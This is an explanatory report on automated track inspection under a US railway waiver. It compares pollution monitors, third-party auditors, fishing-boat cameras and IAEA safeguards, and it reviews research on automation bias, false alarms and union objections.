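A daily monitor still needs somebody to keep it switched on. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests whether monitors stop working on days when officials expect high pollution. At a Jersey City monitor that people suspected was deliberately shut down during a 2013 traffic jam, the sampling rate was 33% lower on pollution-alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, the paper found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Most monitors showed no such pattern, but the local agencies that run them lose nothing by missing a bad day, whereas a power station pays for its missing hours.

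### Who chooses and pays the checker

The Chinese and American studies compare official data with satellite measurements. An experiment in the western Indian state of Gujarat changed the incentives of the people who collected the data. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and filed a report with the regulator.

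The system had strong protections on paper. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of one who filed inaccurate reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

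Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They assigned half of the plants at random to a new system with four parts:

- The regulator's scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring.
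- Independent engineers made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the limit, many of them just below it. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Six months after the last audit, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution the most.

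This trial is the best available evidence that honest checking reduces the harm itself, because the researchers assigned plants at random and measured pollution separately. They introduced all four parts together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, but they did find non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay in the second year helped.

In China, central payment was not enough to keep monitoring firms from forming ties with the cities they monitored. In 2016 the central government transferred the running of city air stations from local officials to six private firms, which it chose by tender and paid directly. It expected firms that ran stations across several provinces to have weaker ties to any one city. Fisman and colleagues found that cities then began buying other things from the firms that ran their stations. The probability that a city gave its monitoring firm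 a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion.

After such a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. The slides for *Strategic Capture of Monitors* put the fall in reported PM2.5 (fine particles) at 6%. Cities also took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station. The researchers calculate that the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them. Cities chose when to sign, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but a purely commercial contract would be unlikely to change the readings at a city's monitoring stations without changing the air.

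Gujarat's auditors and China's station operators were both paid from a central source. In Gujarat, independent engineers repeated the measurements, and the results affected the auditors' income. The Chinese operators could earn additional money from the cities they monitored, and no rule barred this. For the railways, this suggests that a federal back-check with consequences would matter more than hiring an outside contractor to run the geometry car, particularly if the contractor also wanted other work from the railway.

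### Cameras on fishing boats

On fishing boats, cameras replace observers, who sail with the crew and record what they catch, including the fish they throw back. These discards matter because landing records leave them out and the fish often die. But observers are expensive, small boats may have no spare bunk, and a crew may fish differently with an observer aboard.

Since 2006, boats that catch groundfish with hook and line or traps in British Columbia have had to carry either an observer or cameras on every trip, and most have chosen cameras. Sensors on the fishing gear and a GPS receiver show when and where the boat is fishing, and the cameras record the catch as it comes aboard. The skipper still keeps a logbook. After the trip, a reviewer watches about 10% of the hauls, chosen at random, and compares the count of each species with the skipper's. If the counts agree closely enough, the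 logbook becomes the official record. If they don't, the reviewer can review the rest of the video at the skipper's expense. People also count the fish when the boat lands them.

Watching a tenth of the video is enough to deter a skipper from lying repeatedly but not from lying once. Suppose a trip has 40 hauls and a reviewer watches four. A skipper who falsifies one haul has a 10% chance of getting caught. Falsifying ten hauls raises the chance to 70%, and falsifying one haul on each of ten trips gives a 65% chance over the season. The cameras record every haul and the reviewer chooses which to watch afterwards, so the skipper can't behave well only on the sampled hauls, the way American cities could on the sampled days of the six-day calendar.

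Van Helmond and colleagues reviewed 100 trials and 12 full programmes around the world in *Electronic monitoring in fisheries* (2020). They concluded that cameras cost less than observers, can cover a more representative part of a fleet and give a better record of where and when boats fish. But someone watching the video may be unable to tell similar species apart, particularly when a trawl net empties a large mixed catch on deck, and a camera can't remove the ear bones that scientists use to work out a fish's age. The trials also tended to use volunteers, some of whom received extra quota for taking part. They show that the equipment can work on willing boats, but they are weaker evidence about fleets required to carry it.

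Governments have moved slowly, partly because many fishers object to the cameras. In 2023 the European Union adopted a law requiring cameras by January 2028 on boats of 18 metres or longer that pose a high risk of illegal discarding. New Zealand began fitting cameras to its inshore fleet the same year, and crews reported many more accidental captures of dolphins and albatrosses after the cameras were installed. In 2025 its government proposed exempting the footage from its freedom-of-information law, which would mean outsiders had to rely on official summaries.

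### Seals and cameras in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material at a plant but can't stay there. When they leave, they put seals on containers and set up cameras that take pictures at short intervals. The seals show whether anyone has opened a container, but they can't prevent it.

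Together, the cameras and seals preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that what they measured is still there and unchanged. Suppose an inspector weighs 100 kilograms of uranium in January and seals the container. If the seal is intact in June and the pictures show nobody moving the container, she doesn't have to weigh it again. The cameras and seals only keep an old measurement valid, but that lets inspectors come less often or do less on each visit.

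If an inspector finds the seal broken, she can weigh the uranium again. This works because the container is still there and she knows how much it should hold. But at a workshop that makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, the recordings are the main evidence. A later visit can't fill a gap in them, because nobody can find out afterwards how many centrifuges the workshop made and sent elsewhere.

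Iran let the International Atomic Energy Agency put cameras in its centrifuge workshops under the nuclear deal of 2015. In February 2021 it stopped handing over the recordings but left the cameras running, so the agency could still hope to get the recordings later. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras. About 40 others stayed under its basic safeguards agreement. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants and measuring the uranium there, but they could no longer keep count of new centrifuges.

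The uncertainty grows with each week without cameras. Suppose, for illustration, that a workshop could make up to 30 rotors a week. After three years, up to 4,680 could be unaccounted for, enough to equip a secret plant. The true number might be close to zero, but the agency would have to rely on Iran's own account. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and couldn't restore it.

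In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. In November 2025 it told its board that it had also lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium at the bombed sites. Its last estimate, for 13 June, was about 441 kilograms enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. By November inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. They had measured this material regularly for years, but now they could only estimate it, and they could not find out what remained unless Iran let them in.

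### How these cases compare with the railway

| Case | What the instruments record | What people still do | Who holds the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power stations | Sulphur dioxide and gas flow | Test the monitor with separate equipment | The plant, which reports hourly figures to the EPA |
| British Columbia fishing boats | Each haul and what the crew discards | Review a random sample; count the landed fish | An outside reviewer after the trip |
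| Nuclear plants | Whether anyone opens or moves an item | Measure the material and examine the seals | The IAEA, if the state hands them over |
| US railways under the waiver | The position of the rails | Visit weekly and check each flagged defect | The railway |

In each of the three older systems, a person could still contradict the instrument or the operator. Where that check was weak, as with the Chinese stack monitors, researchers found signs of false reporting as soon as reporting honestly became expensive. The railway waiver allows a similar check but doesn't require one.

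The cases differ most in what the monitor leaves out. A stack monitor measures the quantity that the law charges for, so replacing occasional tests with a continuous record loses little if the readings are accurate. Fishing cameras can't do all of an observer's work, so other people have to collect the biological samples. On the railway, the cancelled visits checked for much that the machine can't detect. The success of stack monitoring is therefore a good argument for measuring track geometry more often, but a poor one for cutting inspections.

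Gaps in the record also have different consequences. A regulator can put a price on a missing hour of sulphur dioxide data, because one ton does about as much damage as the next and the plant can pay later, but nobody can price a missing month at a centrifuge workshop. A missed stretch of track is an intermediate case, since the railway can test it the following week but a train may derail there first. Charging for untested miles wouldn't prevent the derailment, but the automatic return to two visits in the association's draft might.

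## When do inspectors rely on the machine, and when do they ignore it?

A person who can contradict the machine is a safeguard only if they look for themselves and are willing to disagree. Some inspectors accept a wrong reading, or take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. Others ignore a correct warning. Psychologists have studied both errors for decades, mostly in laboratories, and economists have since observed food inspectors on the job overruling a list that was better than their own.

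### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names two errors. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that works. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. After the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

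Lee and See argue that people rely on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully, and that this trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's reliability. An inspector's trust should vary by type of fault, because the system's reliability does. For example, a geometry car may deserve a great deal of trust for measuring gauge but none for detecting loose bolts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without checking other evidence. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or miss problems the machine didn't flag (errors of omission). Complacency means watching the machine too little, so that people catch fewer of its malfunctions than they would doing the job by hand. Researchers mostly treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*,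 traced both to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, so a railway employee who reviews track geometry data between other duties is likely to become complacent.

### How strong is automation bias?

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, describes a flight simulation with non-pilots in which people with an automated aid had a detection rate of 59%, against 97% for those without one. Of those with the aid, 65% followed wrong advice even though other evidence contradicted it.

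Professionals make the same errors. In another experiment Bertović describes, experienced readers examined 60 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of which showed cancer. Some readers used software that marked suspicious areas. The software missed 9 cancers and marked the wrong place for 11 more, and the readers who used it found fewer of those cancers than the readers who didn't. Cancer is much rarer in real screening, so the size of the effect may be different there.

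Later reviews make the bias look less uniform. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, still call it a critical challenge in healthcare, law and public administration. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't, and the difference lies largely in who took part. Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. Where experts did a task from their own job, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none. (The subtotals come to ten positive studies, so the survey may have counted one twice.)

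Reviewers disagree about the other influences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias varies by task, interface and accountability. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure made people rely more on automation in some studies and less in others. Inexperienced doctors were more likely than experienced ones to change their diagnoses when software disagreed with them, yet Bertović cites research on pilots in which experience increased reliance. Because results differ across tasks and professions, evidence from people who do inspections is preferable.

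### Trainees with a flawed list

Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws in a material without damaging it, for example with ultrasound. Bertović gave 70 trainees in this field a task based on real work, checking welds on canisters for spent nuclear fuel. They received seven images and a list of defects with measurements, supposedly produced by software, and had to check that the list was complete and the sizes were right. Bertović had prepared the list and planted seven errors in it. It left out three of the 36 real defects, gave two wrong sizes and included two false alarms.

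The 68 trainees in the final analysis accepted an average of 3.8 of the seven errors, and nobody caught all seven. Bertović recorded the screens of 44 trainees and found that only 17 of them measured every defect. Trainees who accepted more errors had checked less.

The same trainees also relied too little on the list. They raised the share of defects found from 91% to 94% but lowered the share correctly sized from 94% to 86%, and 71% of them changed at least one size that was already right. Bertović suspects that many had misapplied the measuring rule, so the changes may reflect measuring mistakes more than distrust.

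Everyone in this experiment had the list, so it can't show directly that the list caused the errors. A separate experiment by Bertović allows a rough comparison, though the images differed. People who evaluated ultrasonic images alone missed about one defect in 37 and wrongly sized five or six. The trainees who started from the software's list missed two in 36 and wrongly sized about five. They seem to have done no better with a mostly correct list than people did without one.

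Bertović also told half the trainees that the software was almost always correct and the other half that it was not always correct, but this didn't change how they rated it. Trainees who rated the software above themselves didn't accept more of its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses the same distinction between the trust people report and the reliance researchers observe. Asking inspectors whether they trust the geometry car will therefore tell a railway little about whether they check its readings.

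### Food inspectors who kept to their own list

Trainees mostly accepted the machine's errors, but working inspectors can be inclined to ignore its advice. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) studied a pilot in which a city's food inspectors received algorithmic suggestions about which restaurants to visit. The paper doesn't name the city, but it was probably Boston, because the more complex algorithm came from a prediction tournament and Glaeser, Hillis and Kominers helped run one there.

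The numbers here come from an earlier draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022). In February and March 2016, inspectors each ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. One algorithm ranked the restaurants by their average number of past violations, and another also used reviews and other data from Yelp. The city mixed the top choices from all three rankings in random order and asked inspectors to work down the list. It told them it had used data to choose some of the restaurants, but didn't mention an algorithm.

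| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% |
| Algorithm using past violations only | 97 | 29% |
| Algorithm using Yelp data only | 108 | 27% |

The restaurants that only inspectors had chosen averaged 6.8 violation points, with serious violations counting for more than minor ones. Those that an algorithm had chosen averaged about five points more. The simple algorithm did as well as the complex one, but the sample was too small to rule out a large difference between them.

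An algorithm's choice was often closer than the restaurant inspectors drove to next, although they said afterwards that the algorithms ignored distance. Their choices weren't significantly more overdue for a visit either. The inspectors seem to have followed rules of thumb, such as favouring older businesses. Their picks had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' picks.

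If the inspectors had made the same number of visits but divided them in proportion to the table's second column, they would have found roughly 10% more violation points. That calculation assumes that the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited, but nobody knows whether they were. Inspectors could also tell which restaurants they had chosen themselves, so their scoring wasn't blind. And a restaurant with many past violations may just have had a strict inspector.

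The result still bears on the railways' promise that inspectors will spend the hours they save in high-risk places, because inspectors who choose the places themselves may go where they would have gone anyway. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* also reports interviews with other departments, and all 55 left inspectors considerable authority over where to go. In one department that had a tool, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used it, according to the draft.

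Taking away the authority to override the machine would be a mistake for some inspectors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. A regulator or employer can learn which group an inspector belongs to by recording each override and its outcome, though that takes many cases per person.

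### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 segments of track, of which 100 are defective. It catches 90% of the defective segments and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound ones. That produces 90 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of the alarms are real. The detector classifies 95% of all segments correctly, but an inspector who visits only the flagged ones finds nothing on about five trips in six, and has a 19% chance of finding nothing on ten trips in a row.

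The table changes one input at a time.

| Detector and track | Alarms | Real alarms | Share real | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| Catches 99% of defects | 594 | 99 | 17% | 1 |
| Wrongly flags 1% of sound segments | 189 | 90 | 48% | 10 |
| Only 10 segments defective | 509 | 9 | 2% | 1 |

Catching more defects barely changes the share of alarms that are real, while cutting false alarms triples it. Good maintenance lowers that share. If a railway repairs 90 of the 100 defects without changing the detector, the share drops from 15% to 2%, and inspectors will conclude that the machine has deteriorated.

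When many alarms are false, people respond by ignoring alarms. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) reports that operators often rely on automated aids too little as well as too much. Bertović cites research suggesting that people stop trusting systems that are less than 70% reliable, although another experiment found over-reliance even at 60%. For 70% of the alarms in the first row to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 38 of the 9,900 sound segments, or about 0.4%.

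Ignoring an alarm that is probably false can still be a bad decision. If a trip costs $100 and 15% of alarms are real, the trip pays for itself whenever an unrepaired defect would cost more than about $650 on average, as most serious track defects surely would. But the inspector has a shift to finish, the trip takes her half an hour, and any derailment may happen months later during someone else's shift. If she checks only half of the 585 alarms, picked at random, she finds about 45 of the 100 defects.

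Railway geometry systems seem to do much better than this example. CSX inspectors reportedly found about two-thirds of the defects the machine flagged. Because most alarms are confirmed, inspectors have less reason to ignore them and more reason to trust the machine when it flags nothing.

### Why rare defects stop people looking

In the example, 10 of the 9,415 segments the detector leaves unflagged are defective, about one in 940. An inspector who checks 40 unflagged segments a day comes across a defective one about once every 24 working days. If she spots half of the defects, she finds one every nine or ten weeks. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* describes the same difficulty in non-destructive testing, where inspectors must stay alert for flaws even though the work is tedious and most items have none.

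Inspectors find it harder to catch a machine's failures as the machine improves. Bertović cites an experiment in which people caught fewer of an automated system's failures as its reliability rose from 35% to 95%. For the faults the machine covers, the inspector and a better machine together usually still find more. Suppose the detector improves from finding 90% of faults to 99%, and the inspector, relying on it more, now catches a tenth of what it misses instead of half. Together they find 99.1% of the faults instead of 95%.

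That doesn't help with faults the machine can't detect. Suppose the machine's good record on geometry makes the inspector look less carefully, and her chance of spotting a loose fastening on each visit falls from 30%, as in the earlier example, to 20%. She would then miss it on all four visits 41% of the time instead of 24%.

### Can someone out of practice verify an alarm?

Many rules, including the conditions of the railway waiver, require a person to verify what the machine flags. This check can remove false alarms, but it can't add defects the machine missed, and it can lose real ones. In the main example, if an inspector correctly confirms 95% of real alarms, 86 of the 100 defects are caught. If her skill declines and she confirms only 70%, 63 are caught, well below what the detector found alone.

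The rule for cases where the inspector is unsure therefore matters. Under the railway waiver, a doubtful reading counts as a defect, which is the safer default. If it counted as sound, any loss of skill would lead to missed defects.

There is reason to expect inspectors to lose some skill when they work with a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging people from reasoning and verifying for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which fluent help from AI language models made people feel they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. But neither source measured how an inspector's skill changes over years of working with a machine. Whether the argument holds for railways depends on what practice inspectors still get under the new arrangement.

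Inspectors who verify the machine's findings still practice measuring rail, but they don't practice searching, because the machine has already supplied the milepost. They search for loose bolts and rotten ties only on inspection visits, and the waiver lets the railway make half as many. A railway could keep each inspector in practice by employing fewer of them, but each would then cover more track and know it less well.

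A regulator could cheaply test the verification step by sending someone to recheck alarms the inspector dismissed. With the numbers above, 100 random dismissals would contain about one real defect if the inspector confirms 95% of real alarms, and about five if she confirms 70%.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Designers often propose showing how confident the machine is in each alarm. Suppose the detector can sort its 585 alarms into 135 strong ones, of which 80 are real, and 450 weak ones, of which 10 are real. The inspector can then start with the strong alarms, 59% of which are real, up from 15% for all alarms together. The risk is that she never gets to the weak alarms and misses the ten defects among them. Showing confidence helps her decide what to check first, but someone still has to decide whether the weak alarms, only 2% of which are real, may go unchecked.

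Explaining why the machine raised an alarm is less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A gauge plot with an exact milepost meets that condition because an inspector can go to the spot and measure, whereas a bare risk score for a restaurant gives the inspector no easy way to check it.

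Warning people that the machine makes mistakes does little, as Bertović's trainees showed, but letting them see it fail works better. Bertović cites research in which people who encountered failures during training later checked more. Among the trainees, those who caught an error early went on to accept an average of 2.9 of the seven errors, compared with 4.1 for those who caught their first error later. Careful trainees would catch errors early anyway, so only part of that gap can come from seeing the machine fail.

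This is the reason for seeding, which means planting known defects without telling the inspector where they are. If a manager planted 50 defects among the 9,415 unflagged segments, an inspector would encounter a defect about once every 157 segments instead of once every 940, and would have more reason to keep looking. The manager could also use the planted defects to estimate how often inspectors detect defects. If inspectors find 30 of the 50, their detection probability is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 75%.

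One way to test reviewers is to insert old defect readings into a copy of the file they examine and keep the original intact for the regulator. This is easier than planting a physical defect, such as a loose bolt on an open line, which would be unacceptable. The inserted readings must look like real defects, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test.

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. Bertović similarly recommends that second inspectors not know what the first one found. In an older survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find anything a previous inspector had missed.

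Regular manual checks on a rotating sample combine this remedy with practice in searching, and they also test the machine. Suppose an inspector examines a random 1,000 of the 10,000 segments each month without seeing the detector's results, and finds half the defects there. Over six months, she will find about three defects that the detector missed if it still catches 90% of them, and about twelve if its rate has fallen to 60%.

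Nobody at a railway should hide a known serious defect from an inspector to keep the test blind. The simplest solution is to schedule a weekly visit just before the monthly machine run, so that the inspector records what she finds before there are new results to see. The railway can then compare the two lists a day later.

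## Why do workers and their unions object, and what would earn their trust?

A track inspector can trust a geometry car and still oppose the waiver, because her safety also depends on what her employer does with the car's readings and how many inspections the regulator lets the employer drop. Most research on trust in automation is about the machine, but the unions' objections are mostly about the employer and the regulator.

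### The machine, the employer and the regulator

The unions trust the inspection machines within their limits. TTD, the umbrella body for transport unions, says the machines detect some geometry defects better than the human eye and notes that members of BMWED, the track workers' union, operate some of them. Two CSX inspectors called the technology a useful tool in the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*. The site is hostile to the railways and to union leaders, and the inspectors were anonymous, so this is weak evidence of what inspectors in general think.

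One of the inspectors wanted more of the machine's data. He said many inspectors were only now getting access to readings that had existed for years. He also complained that the machines always ran on the same track and never measured two other tracks in his territory. If CSX listed those tracks under the waiver, the machine would have to cover them every month.

The unions trust the employers much less. *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections* (Lassen, 2025) reports the reaction of Jared Cassity of SMART-TD, a union that represents train crews, when the FRA granted the waiver. He said nothing had stopped the railways from running more machines, and concluded that they wanted fewer inspections and lower staff costs. He is right that the railways needed the waiver only to cut visits, though they may also have had safety reasons. TTD also says Norfolk Southern routinely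 limited the time its railcar inspectors had for their work. Anyone who believes that will doubt that the company would give track inspectors more time per mile.

Both unions and railways have had reasons to distrust the regulator. In October 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration wrote that geometry systems were "not a substitute for visual track inspections". Little more than a year later, it let railways use them in place of half the visual inspections. The evidence had barely changed, but a new president had taken office. The World Socialist Web Site points out that the FRA's new head, David Fink, used to be president of a railway that CSX later bought. The railways, for their part, complained about his predecessor, Amit Bose. According to Lassen, the agency refused some requests under Bose and left others unanswered.

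In *BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, Cardwell (2025) said that photographs and reports from his union's members had forced the FRA to impose the waiver's limits. This may be partly true, since the railways got less than they asked for, but the reason the FRA gave was the weekly visits in its test programmes.

### More machines and the same number of visits

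BMWED wants railways to run the machines more often than the rules require and to keep both weekly visits. This position is hard to dispute if detection is the only concern. In the earlier invented example, eight visits and one machine run missed fewer faults of each kind than four visits and one machine run.

Some defences of the waiver don't address this. Sam Graves, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, said automated inspections catch problems "invisible to the naked eye", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*. That is a reason to run the machines, which the unions support. The railways argue more convincingly that inspectors' limited hours would be better spent checking switches, crossings and rail joints than driving over sound track.

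The industry's safety record doesn't settle the matter either. Arguing against another rail safety measure, Ian Jefferies, president of the Association of American Railroads, said that track-caused accidents and employee injury rates reached record lows in 2025, and credited investment and technology, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. But no railway used the new waiver until spring 2026, so apart from the lines under BNSF's older waiver, railways set those records while people were still supposed to inspect busy track twice a week. The figures fit the unions' preferred arrangement at least as well as the railways'.

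### Problems that are not yet defects

TTD says machines only detect defects, while inspectors identify problems before they become defects. The claim about machines is wrong, because a geometry system measures every stretch of track, including those within the limits. Suppose monthly runs measure the gauge at one spot as 57.0, 57.1, 57.2 and 57.3 inches, where the limit is 57.5. The trend suggests that the track will reach the limit in about two months, and no inspector could see that trend from a truck. Finding a trend takes several runs, because the Federal Railroad Administration allows repeated measurements of the same spot to differ by an eighth of an inch, which is more than one month's change in this example.

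The claim about inspectors is stronger, because an inspector can sometimes see a blocked drain or a bad tie before the rail moves, and clearing the drain may prevent a geometry defect. The machine can show that the gauge is widening, but someone has to inspect the track to find out why.

Inspectors also have some freedom to act early. In a 2026 rule on track safety, the Federal Railroad Administration told BMWED that it expects inspectors to protect against a geometry condition before it reaches the limit if they fear it will get worse before the next inspection. Under the waiver, that inspection may be a week away instead of three or four days, so a careful inspector should slow trains for milder conditions than before. If railways discourage this, the weekly inspection will provide less protection than intended.

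The waiver's reports can't show how often inspectors prevent defects, because they count only the defects that people and machines find. Cardwell has asked members to record everything the machines miss. Those records can prove that particular misses happened, but they can't show how common misses are without a count of what the machines catch.

### Who decides when to repair

An inspector who finds a defect has to act at once, but under the waiver the railroad can wait for a review, and then up to 24 hours more, before acting on most of the machine's findings. Unions object that this takes the decision away from the person on the track and lets trains run over known problems.

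The railways reply that machines find the defect sooner. For geometry faults, the time saved outweighs a short delay for review and repair. In the earlier example, an inspector had a 5% chance of spotting such a fault on each visit, so an inspector visiting twice a week would take ten weeks on average to find it. A monthly machine run with a 95% chance would find it in about 17 days on average, or 19 including two days for review and repair.

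But the railway could have both earlier detection and quick repair. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2024 proposal on machine inspections would have required railways to act within one hour of the machine passing over a defect. The agency estimated that railways would need to hire 94 people to do this, and that the whole proposal would cost about $13.7 million a year.

Accidents caused by track geometry cost the larger railways $191.6 million in reported damage from 2014 to 2023, or about $19 million a year. The proposal would have had to prevent about 70% of that damage to pay for itself, and the FRA claimed only a partial offset. The damage figure presumably leaves out deaths and injuries, so the case for a one-hour limit depends largely on how many of those it would prevent. A limit of several hours might have kept most of the benefit at a lower cost, but the FRA did not estimate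 the effects of one.

### Jobs and injuries

Whether automation eliminates inspectors' jobs depends on the accompanying rule. The 2024 proposal would have created jobs because it kept every visit and required a fast response to the machine's findings. The waiver allows fewer visits, which frees up inspectors' time.

Suppose ten inspectors each spend 24 hours of a 40-hour week on routine visits. Halving the visits frees 120 hours a week. The railway can spend all those hours on closer inspections or cut three jobs, but not both. The waiver lets the railway choose. BNSF inspector Christie Lee's account of growing territories, described earlier, suggests some of the savings go to cutting jobs, though it covers only one place.

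Unions want to protect jobs, and railways save money when they cut inspection visits. These interests are reasons to check both sides' claims about safety, but they don't make the claims false. Railways also argue that fewer visits mean fewer injuries to inspectors. That is plausible because inspectors would spend less time near moving trains, though some would have to go back out to verify what the machine found.

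The waiver's reports can test the railways' claims better than the unions'.

| Claim | Who makes it | What the reports can show |
|---|---|---|
| Machines find geometry faults earlier | Railways | Partly; a falling defect rate would fit, but so would extra maintenance |
| Inspectors spend the hours saved in riskier places | Railways | Yes, if the railway records the place and reason for each visit |
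| Fewer inspectors get hurt | Railways | Only if the railway volunteers the data |
| Inspectors fix problems before they become defects | Unions | No, because the reports count defects |
| Repairs wait for someone to review the data | Unions | No, because the reports have no required field for the delay |
| Railways cut inspectors' jobs | Unions | No, because the reports don't cover staff numbers |

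The FRA could close the last two gaps by adding columns to the monthly report for the time of each review and the number of inspectors on each line.

### The 2024 proposals and the Secure Tracks Act

The unions supported the FRA's 2024 proposal on machine inspections. Besides the one-hour limit, it would have required railways to give each inspector the latest machine report for the track. It would also have stopped railways from counting someone as the visual inspector while that person was operating the machine or reading its results.

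The industry opposed the proposed rule. According to TTD, the railways' associations called the required three or four runs a year "too onerous", which TTD took as proof that their real aim was to cut visits. But they may really have objected to the one-hour limit, since the FRA thought the railways were already making that many runs, and nearly all of its cost estimate came from the limit. The FRA extended the comment period, but no final rule appears to have followed.

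Another proposal that October would have given workers a say before a railway filed for a waiver. Petitioners would have had to document "meaningful good faith consultation" with affected groups, including unions. They could also have cited evidence that a waiver would not eliminate jobs to support the case that it was in the public interest. Lassen says the rule would have required railways to ensure that automated inspections didn't eliminate jobs, but the text made job protection only one factor among several.

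The Federal Railroad Administration said that consultation should not be a box-ticking exercise. Yet when it estimated the costs, it assumed that half of the consultations would take one hour and half would take four. That is enough time to tell a union about a plan, but not to rework the plan. The agency withdrew the proposal that December, so the law still does not require such consultation.

In 2026 the unions' position became a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Secure Tracks Act*. Senators Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Senate version. The text that Titus added to the House highway bill would require both inspectors' visits and machine runs. Its machine schedule is lighter than the waiver's, with four runs a year instead of twelve on the busiest fast track, but it would also cover the faster crossovers, which the waiver leaves out. The amendment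 would also give the inspector sole authority over train movements for repairs on track that is out of service.

The House committee adopted the amendment 35 to 31. Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, voted against it because he and Graves had agreed to keep controversial amendments out, according to The Spokesman-Review. Larsen had earlier urged the FRA to reject the waiver. According to BMWED (2026), the amendment's Republican co-sponsor was Jeff Van Drew, who will not be on the committee in the next Congress.

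The full House never voted on the highway bill. Less than two weeks before the existing law was due to expire, Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicted another extension and new negotiations in 2027. The House and Senate bills will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January unless they pass first.

The track amendment could still return. Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, has said the talks won't start from scratch, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). Campaigners want him to drop the old bill, but mainly because of its road spending. Every Democrat on the committee except Larsen voted for the amendment, and their party will now have the majority, so the amendment's chances in the House look better than they did in May.

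### Cameras on deck and logs in the cab

Fishers and truck drivers object to monitoring partly because it records them personally. The railway machine records the track, so track inspectors have less reason to worry about privacy. Its data could still be used against an inspector if, say, it showed wide gauge on a stretch of track the day after he approved it. TTD's and BMWED's main statements against the waiver don't raise this concern.

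A fishing boat is the crew's workplace and, on longer trips, their home. Fishers complain about being filmed there, paying for the equipment and who may see the video. If the government holds the recordings, outsiders may be able to request them. New Zealand's proposal to exempt footage from its freedom-of-information law would ease this worry.

In British Columbia, most of the boats that had to carry either cameras or an observer carried cameras. This shows that workers may accept a monitor when it replaces something they like less, but it isn't good evidence that they trust cameras, because the alternative was a stranger on board for every trip. Track inspectors are in a different position because the machine replaces some of their own work.

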